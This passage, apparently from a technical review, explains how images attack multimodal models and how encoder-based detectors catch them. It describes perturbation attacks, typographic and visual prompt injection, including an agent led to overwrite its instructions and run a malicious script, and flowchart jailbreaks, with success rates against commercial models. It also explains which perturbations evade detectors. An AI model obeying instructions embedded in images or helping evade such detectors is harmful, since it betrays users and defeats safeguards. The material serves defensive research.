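# Detecting adversarial images, typographic attacks and visual jailbreaks from the internal features of vision encoders

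## How does an image reach the language model, and how can it carry an attack?

A multimodal model that accepts images and text has two main networks. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called vectors, and a language model uses those vectors and the user's words to generate an answer. Anyone who controls the image therefore controls part of the language model's input. Security researchers have found three main ways to exploit this: small pixel changes that make the model misidentify what the image shows, misleading text or instructions placed in the image, and images that bypass the model's safety training.

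Every image must pass through the encoder before the language model can respond to it, so a detector that reads the encoder's internal activations might catch a hostile image early. The quantities it reads, called features, can be directions in the activations, single units, attention patterns or distances between two vectors.

### From pixels to tokens

The most common kind of image encoder is the vision transformer. Software first scales the image to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into square patches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the model family behind many of today's encoders. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, each patch is 14 pixels wide, so an image of that size gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder converts each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds information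 about its position. It also adds one extra vector, the CLS token, which starts with no image content and gathers a summary of the whole image.

The tokens then go through a stack of layers, 24 of them in ViT-L/14. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads work out, for every token, how much weight each other token should get, and bring over a weighted mix of their contents; this is how the patch with the dog's ear comes to influence the CLS token. A small network called an MLP then transforms each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

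h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The running sum is called the residual stream. A detector can read it after any layer, but the choice matters because early layers mostly represent textures and edges, while later ones represent objects and meaning.

After its last layer, CLIP multiplies the CLS token by a matrix to get the embedding, a single vector for the whole image. Many multimodal models don't use this embedding. They take the patch tokens, often from the second-to-last layer, and pass them through a projector, a small network that converts each token into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors much as it processes text. A detector built on the CLIP embedding may therefore rely on a summary of the image that the language model does not receive.

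Some newer designs have no single junction of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which presents the detector SAEgis, used the open model Qwen2.5-VL rather than its successor, Qwen3-VL, because Qwen3-VL feeds visual signals into several layers of the language model. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their architectures, so the path just described is only a plausible guess for those systems.

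### Why the encoder can read

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. Each training step used a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. Write uᵢ for the embedding of image i and vⱼ for the embedding of caption j, both scaled to length one, so that their product uᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine similarity. With sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ/τ, where τ is a learned scaling constant, the training loss is

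L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ].

The first term rewards the encoders for picking the right caption for each image out of all N captions, and the second for picking the right image for each caption. Training pulls the true pairs together and pushes apart the false ones, of which there are about a billion per batch. To classify a new image, a user embeds it along with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

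Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to recognize text in images, although nobody set out to teach it to. It probably learned this because captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or a book cover, and an encoder that embeds the lettering close to the caption will match more pairs. As a result, the written word for a thing and the thing itself push the embedding in similar directions. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes text in the image as competing with the visual evidence for the final similarity score. It adds that SigLIP, a later encoder with a different loss function, remains open to the same confusion.

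### Three ways to attack through a picture

A perturbation attack changes many pixels by a little. The attacker uses optimisation to find a pattern δ that, added to the image, makes the model see something else, while no single value changes by more than a budget ε:

max |δ| ≤ ε.

A digital image stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range, which people rarely notice. Many papers use a budget of 16/255, or about 6%. In one demonstration from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers uploaded an altered photograph of a panda to the ordinary browser versions of a GPT, a Gemini and a Claude model, and all three described a dog.

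A typographic attack needs no optimisation. The attacker puts readable text into the scene, and the model relies on the words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described these attacks on CLIP. In the best-known example, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that the attack requires "no more technology than pen and paper" and gives another example, in which CLIP mistook a dog for a piggy bank once dollar signs covered the picture.

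When the text is an instruction, the attack is a visual prompt injection. These attacks matter most for agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) sent one prepared image and one text message to an OpenClaw agent connected to a public chat channel. The agent overwrote a file of its standing instructions, and a follow-up message got it to download and run a malicious script.

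A visual jailbreak targets the model's safety training, and it comes in two forms. In the first, the attacker optimises an image's pixels until the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The image may look to a person like an ordinary photograph with slight noise. In the second, the attacker writes the forbidden request as text in the image, for instance in the boxes of a flowchart, and asks the model to fill in the details. The two forms give a detector very different evidence, because the optimised image may contain statistical traces that no camera produces, while the flowchart is a normal image with a hostile meaning.

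Injections and jailbreaks can both use text in the image, but they differ in who is attacking whom. A jailbreaker is usually the user, so the image does not have to compete with an honest request. An injection has to divert the model from what an innocent user asked for, which Chen and colleagues found to be much harder than earlier work had suggested.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with full access, also called white-box access, has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. Against a closed model, an attacker can craft the image on freely available models and hope that it transfers to the target, or send images to the target and learn from its replies.

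Attacks transfer between models because their encoders resemble one another. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how different networks arrange the same 1,000 images relative to each other, and found that late layers of CLIP encoders are strongly similar to late layers of the encoders inside two multimodal models. An image that an attacker moves to the wrong place in CLIP's feature space therefore tends to land in the wrong place in other encoders too.

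Any of the attackers above may or may not know about the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker does know about it and designs the image to fool both the model and the detector. A detection rate measured on attackers who don't know about the detector is weak evidence of how well it catches those who do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "adaptive" differently, for attackers who adjust each attempt to the model's last answer, whether or not they know of a detector.

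### How well the attacks work on strong models

All three attacks still succeed against commercial models from 2026. The broadest evidence for jailbreaks comes from *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026), which generated 47,524 attacks on open models and then tried samples of them on closed ones. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Source |
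|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation at 16/255: model describes the attacker's chosen picture | 77% (GPT-5.4) | 82% (Claude 4.6) | 81% (Gemini 3.1) | Nie and colleagues |
| Prompt injection: model reveals private data | 99% (GPT-5.5) | 90% (Opus 4.7) | 99% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Chen and colleagues |
| Prompt injection: model makes the exact tool call the attacker wants | 47% (GPT-5.5) | 47% (Opus 4.7) | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Chen and colleagues |
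| Jailbreak: request drawn as a flowchart | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 67% (Opus 4.8) | 37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Gallivanone and colleagues |
| Jailbreak: request placed among distracting pictures | 83% (GPT-5.5) | 78% (Opus 4.8) | 66% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Gallivanone and colleagues |
| Jailbreak: adversarial image paired with adversarial prompt | 49% (GPT-5.5) | 39% (Opus 4.8) | 38% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Gallivanone and colleagues |

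The rows measure different things, so they do not rank the attacks by danger. For the perturbations, Nie and colleagues had a language model compare a description of the altered image with a description of the image the attacker wanted the target to see, and counted a similarity above 0.5 as success. That threshold is not especially high, but their other tests support the result. On six commercial models, accuracy at answering questions about pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. When asked to screen images for unsafe content, GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it; for Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help; on GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high reasoning setting. The attack was less successful with the smaller budget of 8/255, averaging 47.7% over six models.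 The researchers made the images using three public CLIP encoders, without querying the targets.

Transferred perturbations can make a closed model see different content in an image, but they rarely make it take a specific action. Chen and colleagues tried to use them to trigger exact tool calls or leaks of private data. Two methods failed every time, even with no limit on the pixel changes, and a third never exceeded a 10% success rate.

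Written instructions did far better with repeated attempts. A single attempt to trigger the tool calls worked in only 4% of cases on Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5, but refining the attack in response to the model's replies raised both rates to 47%. An attacker who cannot query the target would succeed about half as often, since 43% of the images that worked on Opus 4.7 also worked on GPT-5.5.

The newest models seem more resistant to injections in general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and an outside firm's attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These rates pool many kinds of injected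 content, so they do not show how well the models resist instructions inside images. Success rates also depend heavily on the number of attempts. In figures cited by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, but 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Text in the physical scene can also carry an attack. Iranmanesh and Liu put stickers with object names into a simulated household where a robot used CLIP to recognise things. Out of 1,199 episodes, they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker in 59. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of those 59, and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. Because the rate covers only those selected episodes, it does not describe robots in general. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested written instructions in real surroundings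 on models for wearable devices and found that distance weakened the attack most. Claude and GPT models resisted better than others but still failed on several tasks.

Gallivanone and colleagues found that requests written into the image were the most effective jailbreaks overall. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that optimised images succeeded 52.3% and 68.9% of the time on two commercial platforms. Results vary widely between models. Another text-in-image method from *PHANTOM* succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 3% on Opus 4.7. An automated judge scored all of these answers, and it tends to count a long, hedged reply with some harmful content as a success, so the percentages are better for comparing attacks than for estimating harm.

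### Where a check can sit

A defender can place a check at five points along the path, and each offers different information.

- At the pixels, a filter has the image exactly as the attacker sent it. It can run text recognition, or blur and compress the picture, without any access to the protected model. It has no information about how the encoder will interpret the result.
- Inside the encoder, a detector can read what the network has made of the picture, layer by layer, before the language model starts. In the usual design the user's prompt plays no part here, so the detector cannot compare an instruction in the image with what the user asked for.
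- At the projector, the visual information is still separate from the text but already in the form that the language model receives.
- In the hidden states of the language model, picture and prompt have merged. A detector there can pick up whether the combined request is harmful, at the price of running at least part of the large model on hostile input.
- At the output, a filter can judge the answer or the tool call itself. That is the most direct evidence of an attack, and the latest. For an agent, the check has to finish before the tool runs.

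Developers can also train the model to resist attacks without adding checks along the image's path. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats such training as a complement to checks on the input and output.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 attacked images and 2 of 100 clean ones.

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 92, or 97.8%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 93.8%.

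All four depend on a threshold, because most detectors produce a score and someone has to choose the score above which an image counts as attacked. AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one attacked image and one clean one, in which the attacked image has the higher score. If that happens in 9,700 of the 10,000 possible pairs, the AUC is 97%. Guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the very low false-positive rates that a busy service needs.

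SAEgis, for example, scores 100 held-out clean images and sets the threshold so that only 2% of them exceed it. This requires no attacked images, which is sensible because a defender cannot know the next attack. The false alarm rate will stay near 2% only if later clean images resemble those 100. The sample is also small, and two false alarms among 100 images are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%.

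Testing on equal numbers of clean and attacked images also inflates precision. If only one image in a thousand is hostile, the same detector will catch 90 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 images and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Its precision falls from 97.8% to about 4%.

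## Do perturbed images land in unusual places in the embedding space?

An encoder turns every image into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and ordinary photographs fill only a small part of it. Researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a thin curved surface. A perturbation attack moves an image's point by changing its pixels in ways that no camera would produce, and the attacker's objective doesn't keep the new point near that surface. If most attacks move points off the surface, a defender can catch them by measuring how far each image's point is from those of ordinary images, without knowing the attacker's goal.

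How far an attack moves an image's embedding away from those of clean images probably depends on the attack's aim. An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong, so the optimiser can push the embedding in whichever direction works best. A targeted attack pulls the embedding toward that of a real image, as when Nie and colleagues got commercial models to describe a picture of the attacker's choice. A perfect targeted attack would place the embedding among those of clean images, where no distance measure could distinguish it. Developers have tested their detectors mainly on untargeted attacks, which should be easier to detect.

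### Why attacked embeddings may leave the usual region

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, worked out a theory of where attacked embeddings go and built a detector on it. They start from the observation that embeddings are anisotropic, which means that they vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. One way to measure this is the effective rank, which roughly counts the directions that a set of embeddings really uses. If pᵢ is the share of the total spread that belongs to direction i, the effective rank is

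exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Effective rank is 10 when ten directions have equal shares and close to 1 when one direction dominates. CLIP and similar models had lower effective ranks than ResNet-50, a conventional classifier trained on labelled photographs.

The theory assumes that clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, as measured by their covariance matrix C. It also assumes that clean embeddings lie within a small distance α of the manifold, and that clean and attacked embeddings both follow Gaussian distributions. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian overall, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that they are approximately Gaussian within a small neighbourhood.

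They then consider an attacker who makes the attacked embeddings as different as possible, statistically, from the clean ones. Their solution turns a clean embedding z into

z′ = λ(C + λI)⁻¹ z,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Along a direction in which clean embeddings have variance s, this multiplies the embedding by λ/(s + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps a tenth of its value, and a direction with variance 0.1 keeps about 91%. The attack suppresses the directions in which clean images differ most and leaves those they hardly use, so the attacked embedding has unusual proportions.

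The main theorem concerns distances. If z′ lies at least γ from the manifold, with γ > 3α, then its expected distance to a random clean embedding u is larger than before the attack:

E‖z′ − u‖ > E‖z − u‖.

The condition on γ can't guarantee this for every image. Suppose the clean embeddings lie within α = 0.1 of a line segment from −10 to 10. An image at one end is on average 10 units from a random clean image. An attack could move it to the middle of the segment and 0.5 units off the line. This meets the condition, but the image is now only about 5 units on average from a random clean one. The theorem is better read as describing a tendency, so the case for the detector depends on measurements.

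In a CLIP model, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that attacked embeddings had more of their length in directions where clean embeddings usually have little. They also reconstructed each embedding from the ten main directions of the clean data, and the reconstructions were less accurate for attacked images.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found similar evidence by adding random noise to images and measuring how far the embeddings moved. They made most of their attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's error while keeping the changes within a fixed budget. Under weak noise, the attacked embeddings moved slightly less than clean ones, as if the attack had moved them into a small stable region. Under strong noise, they moved much further, back toward the region where clean images lie. The pattern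 held at budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and when the researchers changed colours or cropped the image instead of adding noise.

The unusual location largely disappeared, however, in two versions of CLIP trained on attacked images. It therefore seems to be a weakness of ordinary encoders and not a general property of attacks. Hardening an encoder removes much of the signal for detecting attacks, but the danger remains. Under attack, the two hardened models classified only 49.86% and 25.86% of images correctly.

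### Four ways to measure an unusual position

GeoDetect compares the embedding z of a new image with a batch of n clean embeddings, using one of four scores. The distances from z to its k nearest neighbours in the batch are r₁, …, r_k.

- The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the average, (1/k) Σⱼ rⱼ. It rises when the image lies far from all the others.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is −[(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r_k)]⁻¹, where r_k is the largest of the k distances. It estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one looks further out from z.
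- Kernel density is (1/n) Σⱼ K(z − zⱼ), where K is a bell-shaped function that is large for nearby points. It estimates how crowded the surroundings are, so an attack should lower it.
- The Mahalanobis distance is √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)], where μ is the average clean embedding. It measures each step in units of the usual spread. Three units along a direction with a standard deviation of 3 count as 1, but along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 they count as 30.

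To see how LID responds to an attack, suppose a clean image has four nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing by 4 and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the LID is 1/0.59 ≈ 1.7. After an attack, the distances are 7, 8, 9 and 10. The logarithms are now −0.36, −0.22, −0.11 and 0, with an average of −0.17, so the LID is about 5.8. The simpler k-nearest-neighbour score rises from 2.5 to 8.5. LID increases because all the points in a cluster are at nearly the same distance from a point far outside it. A slightly larger radius therefore takes in many more neighbours, as it would in a space of many dimensions.

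For CLIP, the researchers used batches of 128 clean images, with k = 10 for the neighbour distance and k = 100 for LID. They calculated LID at several layers and combined the values using a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on clean and attacked examples. The other three scores use only the final image embedding and a threshold.

### How well distance works

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten optimisation steps. Besides CLIP, they tested ALBEF and TCL, two older models in which an extra network combines the image and text embeddings. The attacks targeted the image embedding, the image and caption together, or the output of the combining network. The table gives AUCs on ImageNet photographs and includes a baseline that uses only the model's confidence in its classification of the image.

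| Model and target of the attack | Neighbour distance | LID | Density | Mahalanobis | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image embedding | 99.65% | 99.31% | 98.72% | 96.62% | 86.10% |
| CLIP, image and caption | 99.67% | 99.50% | 99.33% | 97.28% | 80.83% |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 98.60% | 91.85% | 96.78% | 99.94% | 92.15% |
| ALBEF, image and caption | 98.64% | 93.85% | 96.67% | 99.93% | 92.14% |
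| ALBEF, combined embedding | 51.92% | 78.77% | 66.83% | 81.41% | 63.03% |

The CLIP in this table uses a convolutional encoder, but results for a vision transformer were similar. When models matched photographs with captions, the neighbour distance reached AUCs of at least 99.5% for the transformer. ImageNet is a more informative test than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and on which all four scores separated clean and attacked images perfectly for the convolutional CLIP.

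When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined embedding, the neighbour distance did little better than guessing. On TCL, the same type of attack lowered its AUC to 32.89% for one set of captioned photographs. This means that in about two thirds of pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image was closer to its neighbours, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. Reversing the score would make it fail on attacks against the image embedding, where the unreversed score had an AUC of 96.10%. LID did better against the combined-embedding attack, with an AUC of 84.72%, because it also uses the combining network.

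This result matters for the many multimodal models whose language model never receives the encoder's summary of the whole image. An attacker can optimise the features the language model does receive, and the summary may still look normal. Tests on CLIP as a classifier do not cover that case.

The results may be slightly inflated because the researchers pooled the clean and attacked images before splitting them at random into calibration and test sets. The clean original of an attacked test image may therefore have helped to set the threshold. This should matter little for a single threshold, but it could matter more for the LID classifier, which has more parameters to fit.

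### Few false alarms are harder to achieve

In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) compared eight detectors on full-size ImageNet photographs, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms at 0.1% of clean images. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million images a day would have about a thousand false alarms daily. Wan and Yang adapted GeoDetect's LID score to a CLIP vision transformer and used a perturbation budget of 3/255, well below the 8/255 of the original tests.

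| Detector | Recall, PGD with 40 steps | Recall, APGD-DLR | False alarms among 100,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID score adapted from GeoDetect | 22.31% | 12.59% | 96 |
| Padding check (TTP) | 95.56% | 59.08% | 89 |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 99.48% | 27 |

APGD-DLR is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and uses a different loss function. The tests in the table used a smaller budget and a stricter threshold than the GeoDetect tests, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed to LID's low recall.

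The padding check, introduced in *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), needs no clean reference images. The detector adds a plain border around the picture, encodes it again and calculates the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. A border hardly changes the embedding of a clean image but changes the embedding of an attacked image considerably, so the detector flags images with a similarity below 0.8. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Li and colleagues reported an average accuracy over eight sets of images of 98.5% with a black border, 98.7% with a white one and 95.8% with a random pattern. Very large borders worked less well because they also changed the embeddings of clean images.

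Malik and colleagues' noise test relies on the same kind of instability. It wrongly flagged almost 10% of clean images, though they chose its threshold to decide when to apply a correction rather than to keep false alarms rare.

VoteAlign learns where attacked images lie instead of assuming that they lie far from clean ones. It feeds the CLS token from layers 4, 8 and 12 of CLIP to three small classifiers, trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. Part of the training concentrates on the clean images that look most like attacks, because these determine how high the threshold has to be. The detector averages the three scores and raises an alarm only if a separate linear classifier agrees. The linear classifier alone caught slightly more attacks, but the combination had 38.5% fewer false alarms. A linear boundary in the encoder's activations is therefore almost enough to separate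 attacked images from clean ones.

VoteAlign outperformed LID even with the same amount of training data. Wan and Yang fitted the LID score on 256 pairs. When they trained VoteAlign on 256 pairs too, it missed about ten attacks on average, compared with one after training on 8,000. The encoder evidently contains much more information about these attacks than the distance scores extract. However, Wan and Yang trained VoteAlign on PGD images with the same perturbation budget as the test images, so it is unclear how well it would detect much smaller or larger perturbations.

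Distance scores can also flag unfamiliar kinds of clean images, because their embeddings can be as unusual as those of attacked images. With a threshold set on ImageNet photographs for a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the LID score flagged 56.95% of clean satellite images. Resetting the threshold on satellite images corrected the false-alarm rate but reduced recall from 84.16% to 28.71%. With either threshold, VoteAlign caught every attack and raised no false alarms on the 2,000 satellite images.

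### Comparing the image with phrases about noise

CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a defender can also describe in words what an attack looks like and measure how close an image is to that description. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea, A4D, which uses ten phrases, including "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering".

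1. The defender takes 200 clean images and calculates the cosine similarity between each image and each phrase, which gives a table of 200 rows and 10 columns.
2. The defender standardises each column, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. A principal component analysis finds the direction v along which the rows of the table vary most.

For a new image, the detector standardises the ten similarities in the same way to get a vector u, then computes the score u·v. For example, with only two phrases and v = (0.71, 0.71), an image whose similarities are 2 and 3 standard deviations above normal would score about 3.5.

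The direction v comes entirely from differences among clean images. It presumably works because some clean images are grainier or have odder textures than others, and attacked images lie further along the same direction. If so, old scans and heavily compressed photographs would probably cause false alarms. Krakover and colleagues acknowledge that the 200 images need to resemble those the detector will later be used on.

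Small changes in wording matter a great deal. "An image with noise" separated clean from attacked images, but "A noisy image" did not separate them at all. The researchers picked the phrases by hand, based on their performance on a validation set, and compared ways of combining the similarities on a set that included attacked images. The detector needs no attacked images once it is in use, but its design benefited from them.

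Before settling on phrases, they tried a plain distance detector, which measures how close an image's embedding is to where attacks tend to push embeddings. Its AUC was 93.87% on FGSM, which changes every pixel in one large step, but only 66.31% on the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The phrases improved the results, but CW and DeepFool, another attack that seeks minimal changes, remained the hardest to detect. The table gives A4D's AUCs for attacks on four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images 64 pixels wide.

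| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.64% | 99.67% | 78.03% | 77.55% |
| ResNet34 | 94.70% | 98.01% | 86.27% | 85.64% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.24% | 98.16% | 77.31% | 78.62% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.80% | 95.38% | 62.83% | 63.47% |

Detecting noisy attacks may not require CLIP. A standard wavelet method that estimates pixel noise had an AUC of 99.64% on FGSM against Wide-ResNet, the same as A4D, and 97.43% on PGD. Its AUC fell to about 50% on CW and DeepFool, so the phrases contribute most where the perturbation doesn't resemble noise.

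None of the four classifiers is CLIP. The attacker optimised the pixels against one of those classifiers and didn't try to control the image's CLIP embedding. In a multimodal model with a CLIP encoder, the attack would target the same network the detector relies on. That could make detection easier, because the embedding would move further, or harder, because the attacker could also steer it away from the ten phrases. Krakover and colleagues' results don't show which would happen. They do support using CLIP as a separate checker for a model with a different encoder, but attacks tend to transfer between encoders, so the checker wouldn't be fully independent.

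### Profiles of many responses

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used 70 prompts unrelated to noise, covering seven everyday categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. A clean photograph of a ship should match the vehicle prompts in a typical pattern, with related prompts getting similar scores. A perturbation that makes the model misidentify the image may produce a plausible top answer but disturb the pattern of scores across the prompts.

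The detector condenses the 70 similarities into 43 measurements. Of these, 28 are the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum for each category.

- Two numbers describe whether the response is concentrated in one category or scattered over several.
- Five come from a graph that links each prompt to the prompts closest in meaning. The main one is the graph energy, ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)², where sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j. It is high when related prompts get very different scores.
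- Three describe how much the scores change when the detector smooths them over the graph.
- Two measure how far the scores in the two strongest categories depart from those of clean images, using a squared Mahalanobis distance.
- Two measure how much the embedding and the scores change when the detector slightly shifts or blurs the image or adjusts its contrast.
- The last is the length of the image embedding. By the paper's own formula this is always 1, because the embedding has already been scaled to length one, so it can't help.

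A small neural network with three hidden layers learns from clean and attacked examples to turn the 43 numbers into a single score, while CLIP is not changed.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested five attacks on three CLIP-style encoders. When they trained and tested the detector on the same kind of attack, AUCs ranged from 91.04% to 99.95%. When they trained it only on PGD and tested it on the other four attacks, AUCs ranged from 90.13% to 99.81%. Those four included the flow attack, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. Although the two ranges are similar, some individual AUCs were much lower after training on PGD. On CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B/16 encoder, for example, the AUC for CW dropped from 99.59% to 90.35%. The PGD-trained detector did better than the one trained on the attack being tested in only one of the 36 comparisons, AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet with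 a ViT-B/32 encoder, where the AUCs were 92.20% and 91.04%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested which measurements mattered by removing groups of them, using CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. The table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Measurements | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 94.69% | 74.10% |
| Categories and graph | 96.71% | 83.95% |
| Categories and small image changes | 97.78% | 88.25% |
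| All 43 | 98.70% | 92.85% |

Small changes to the image gave the largest single improvement, which is consistent with the padding and noise experiments. They also add computation, because the encoder has to process four versions of every image. The 92.85% recall comes with a false-positive rate of 5%, fifty times Wan and Yang's target, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a busy service.

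Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried a much simpler score, CLIP's confidence in its top answer. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, its AUC was at least 99.42% on every attack, and it beat the full profile of 43 measurements on four of the five. On STL-10, a set of images 96 pixels wide, it did poorly, with AUCs as low as 58.27%. The full profile works more evenly across datasets but, like GeoDetect's scores, loses much of its accuracy against an attacker who knows about the detector.

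### Smaller perturbations hide better

Krakover and colleagues found that the average embedding of attacked images moved steadily further from that of clean ones as the perturbation budget grew, so an attacker can make detection harder by changing the image less. This is one likely reason why CW and DeepFool, which stop close to the smallest change that fools the model, are so hard to detect. The reason Krakover and colleagues emphasise is that these attacks tend to change the image along the edges of objects, while FGSM and PGD leave something closer to random noise. Their experiments do not separate the effect of the perturbation's size from that of its pattern.

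Attacks also seem easier to detect when they keep optimising after they have succeeded. In Wan and Yang's tests, raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 100 at the same budget increased the padding check's recall from 95.56% to 98.76%, and most of the other detectors improved too. The extra optimisation probably pushes the embedding further out. This may also explain why CW looks so much easier to catch in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results than in A4D's. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set CW to continue until the model was wrong by a wide margin, and they also trained their detector on attacked images.

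Such differences make it risky to rank the detectors by their published AUCs. Wan and Yang used a budget of 3/255, Li and colleagues 4/255, and the GeoDetect and A4D teams 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far allowed changes of up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10/255, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.03 on STL-10. Their images and most of those in the A4D tests are also much smaller than ordinary photographs. Enlarging a 32-pixel image sevenfold in each direction, as CLIP requires, leaves the clean version smooth, so an attack that adds fine detail may stand out more than it would in a sharp photograph.

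A smaller perturbation usually makes an attack weaker, as it did when Nie and colleagues halved their budget of 16/255. The main tests of the embedding detectors stop at about 10/255, so their recall against the 16/255 attack is unknown. The larger budget should make that attack easier to detect, but it is also designed to imitate a real picture's embedding, which could make it harder to detect.

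## Do individual features inside the encoder reveal perturbations?

An attack that imitates another picture can give an image an ordinary-looking final embedding. But it has to change the encoder's earlier activations to do so, and some of those changes may be rare in clean images. A detector can look for them in each token at each layer, which gives it far more data than the final embedding alone.

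Most individual values in the encoder's activations are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have built detectors by training a second network to split the activations into simpler parts, and by calculating a direction in which attacks tend to push the activations.

### Splitting activations into features

One unit in CLIP can respond strongly to both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, with each concept spread over several of them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the mixing. It turns an activation vector v into a list of numbers, a, that is usually longer than v and consists almost entirely of zeros, and then rebuilds v from that list. The basic version described by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language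 Models*, works in two steps:

a = ReLU(W_encᵀ(v − b)), and then v̂ = W_decᵀa + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is the strength of one SAE feature, and each feature has a direction in the matrix W_dec. The rebuilt vector v̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the constant b. A token from a cat's cheek might be rebuilt as 3.1 times a direction for fur plus 1.4 times a direction for whiskers, plus b, with thousands of other features at zero.

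Training requires no labels. It adjusts the two matrices and b to minimise

L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

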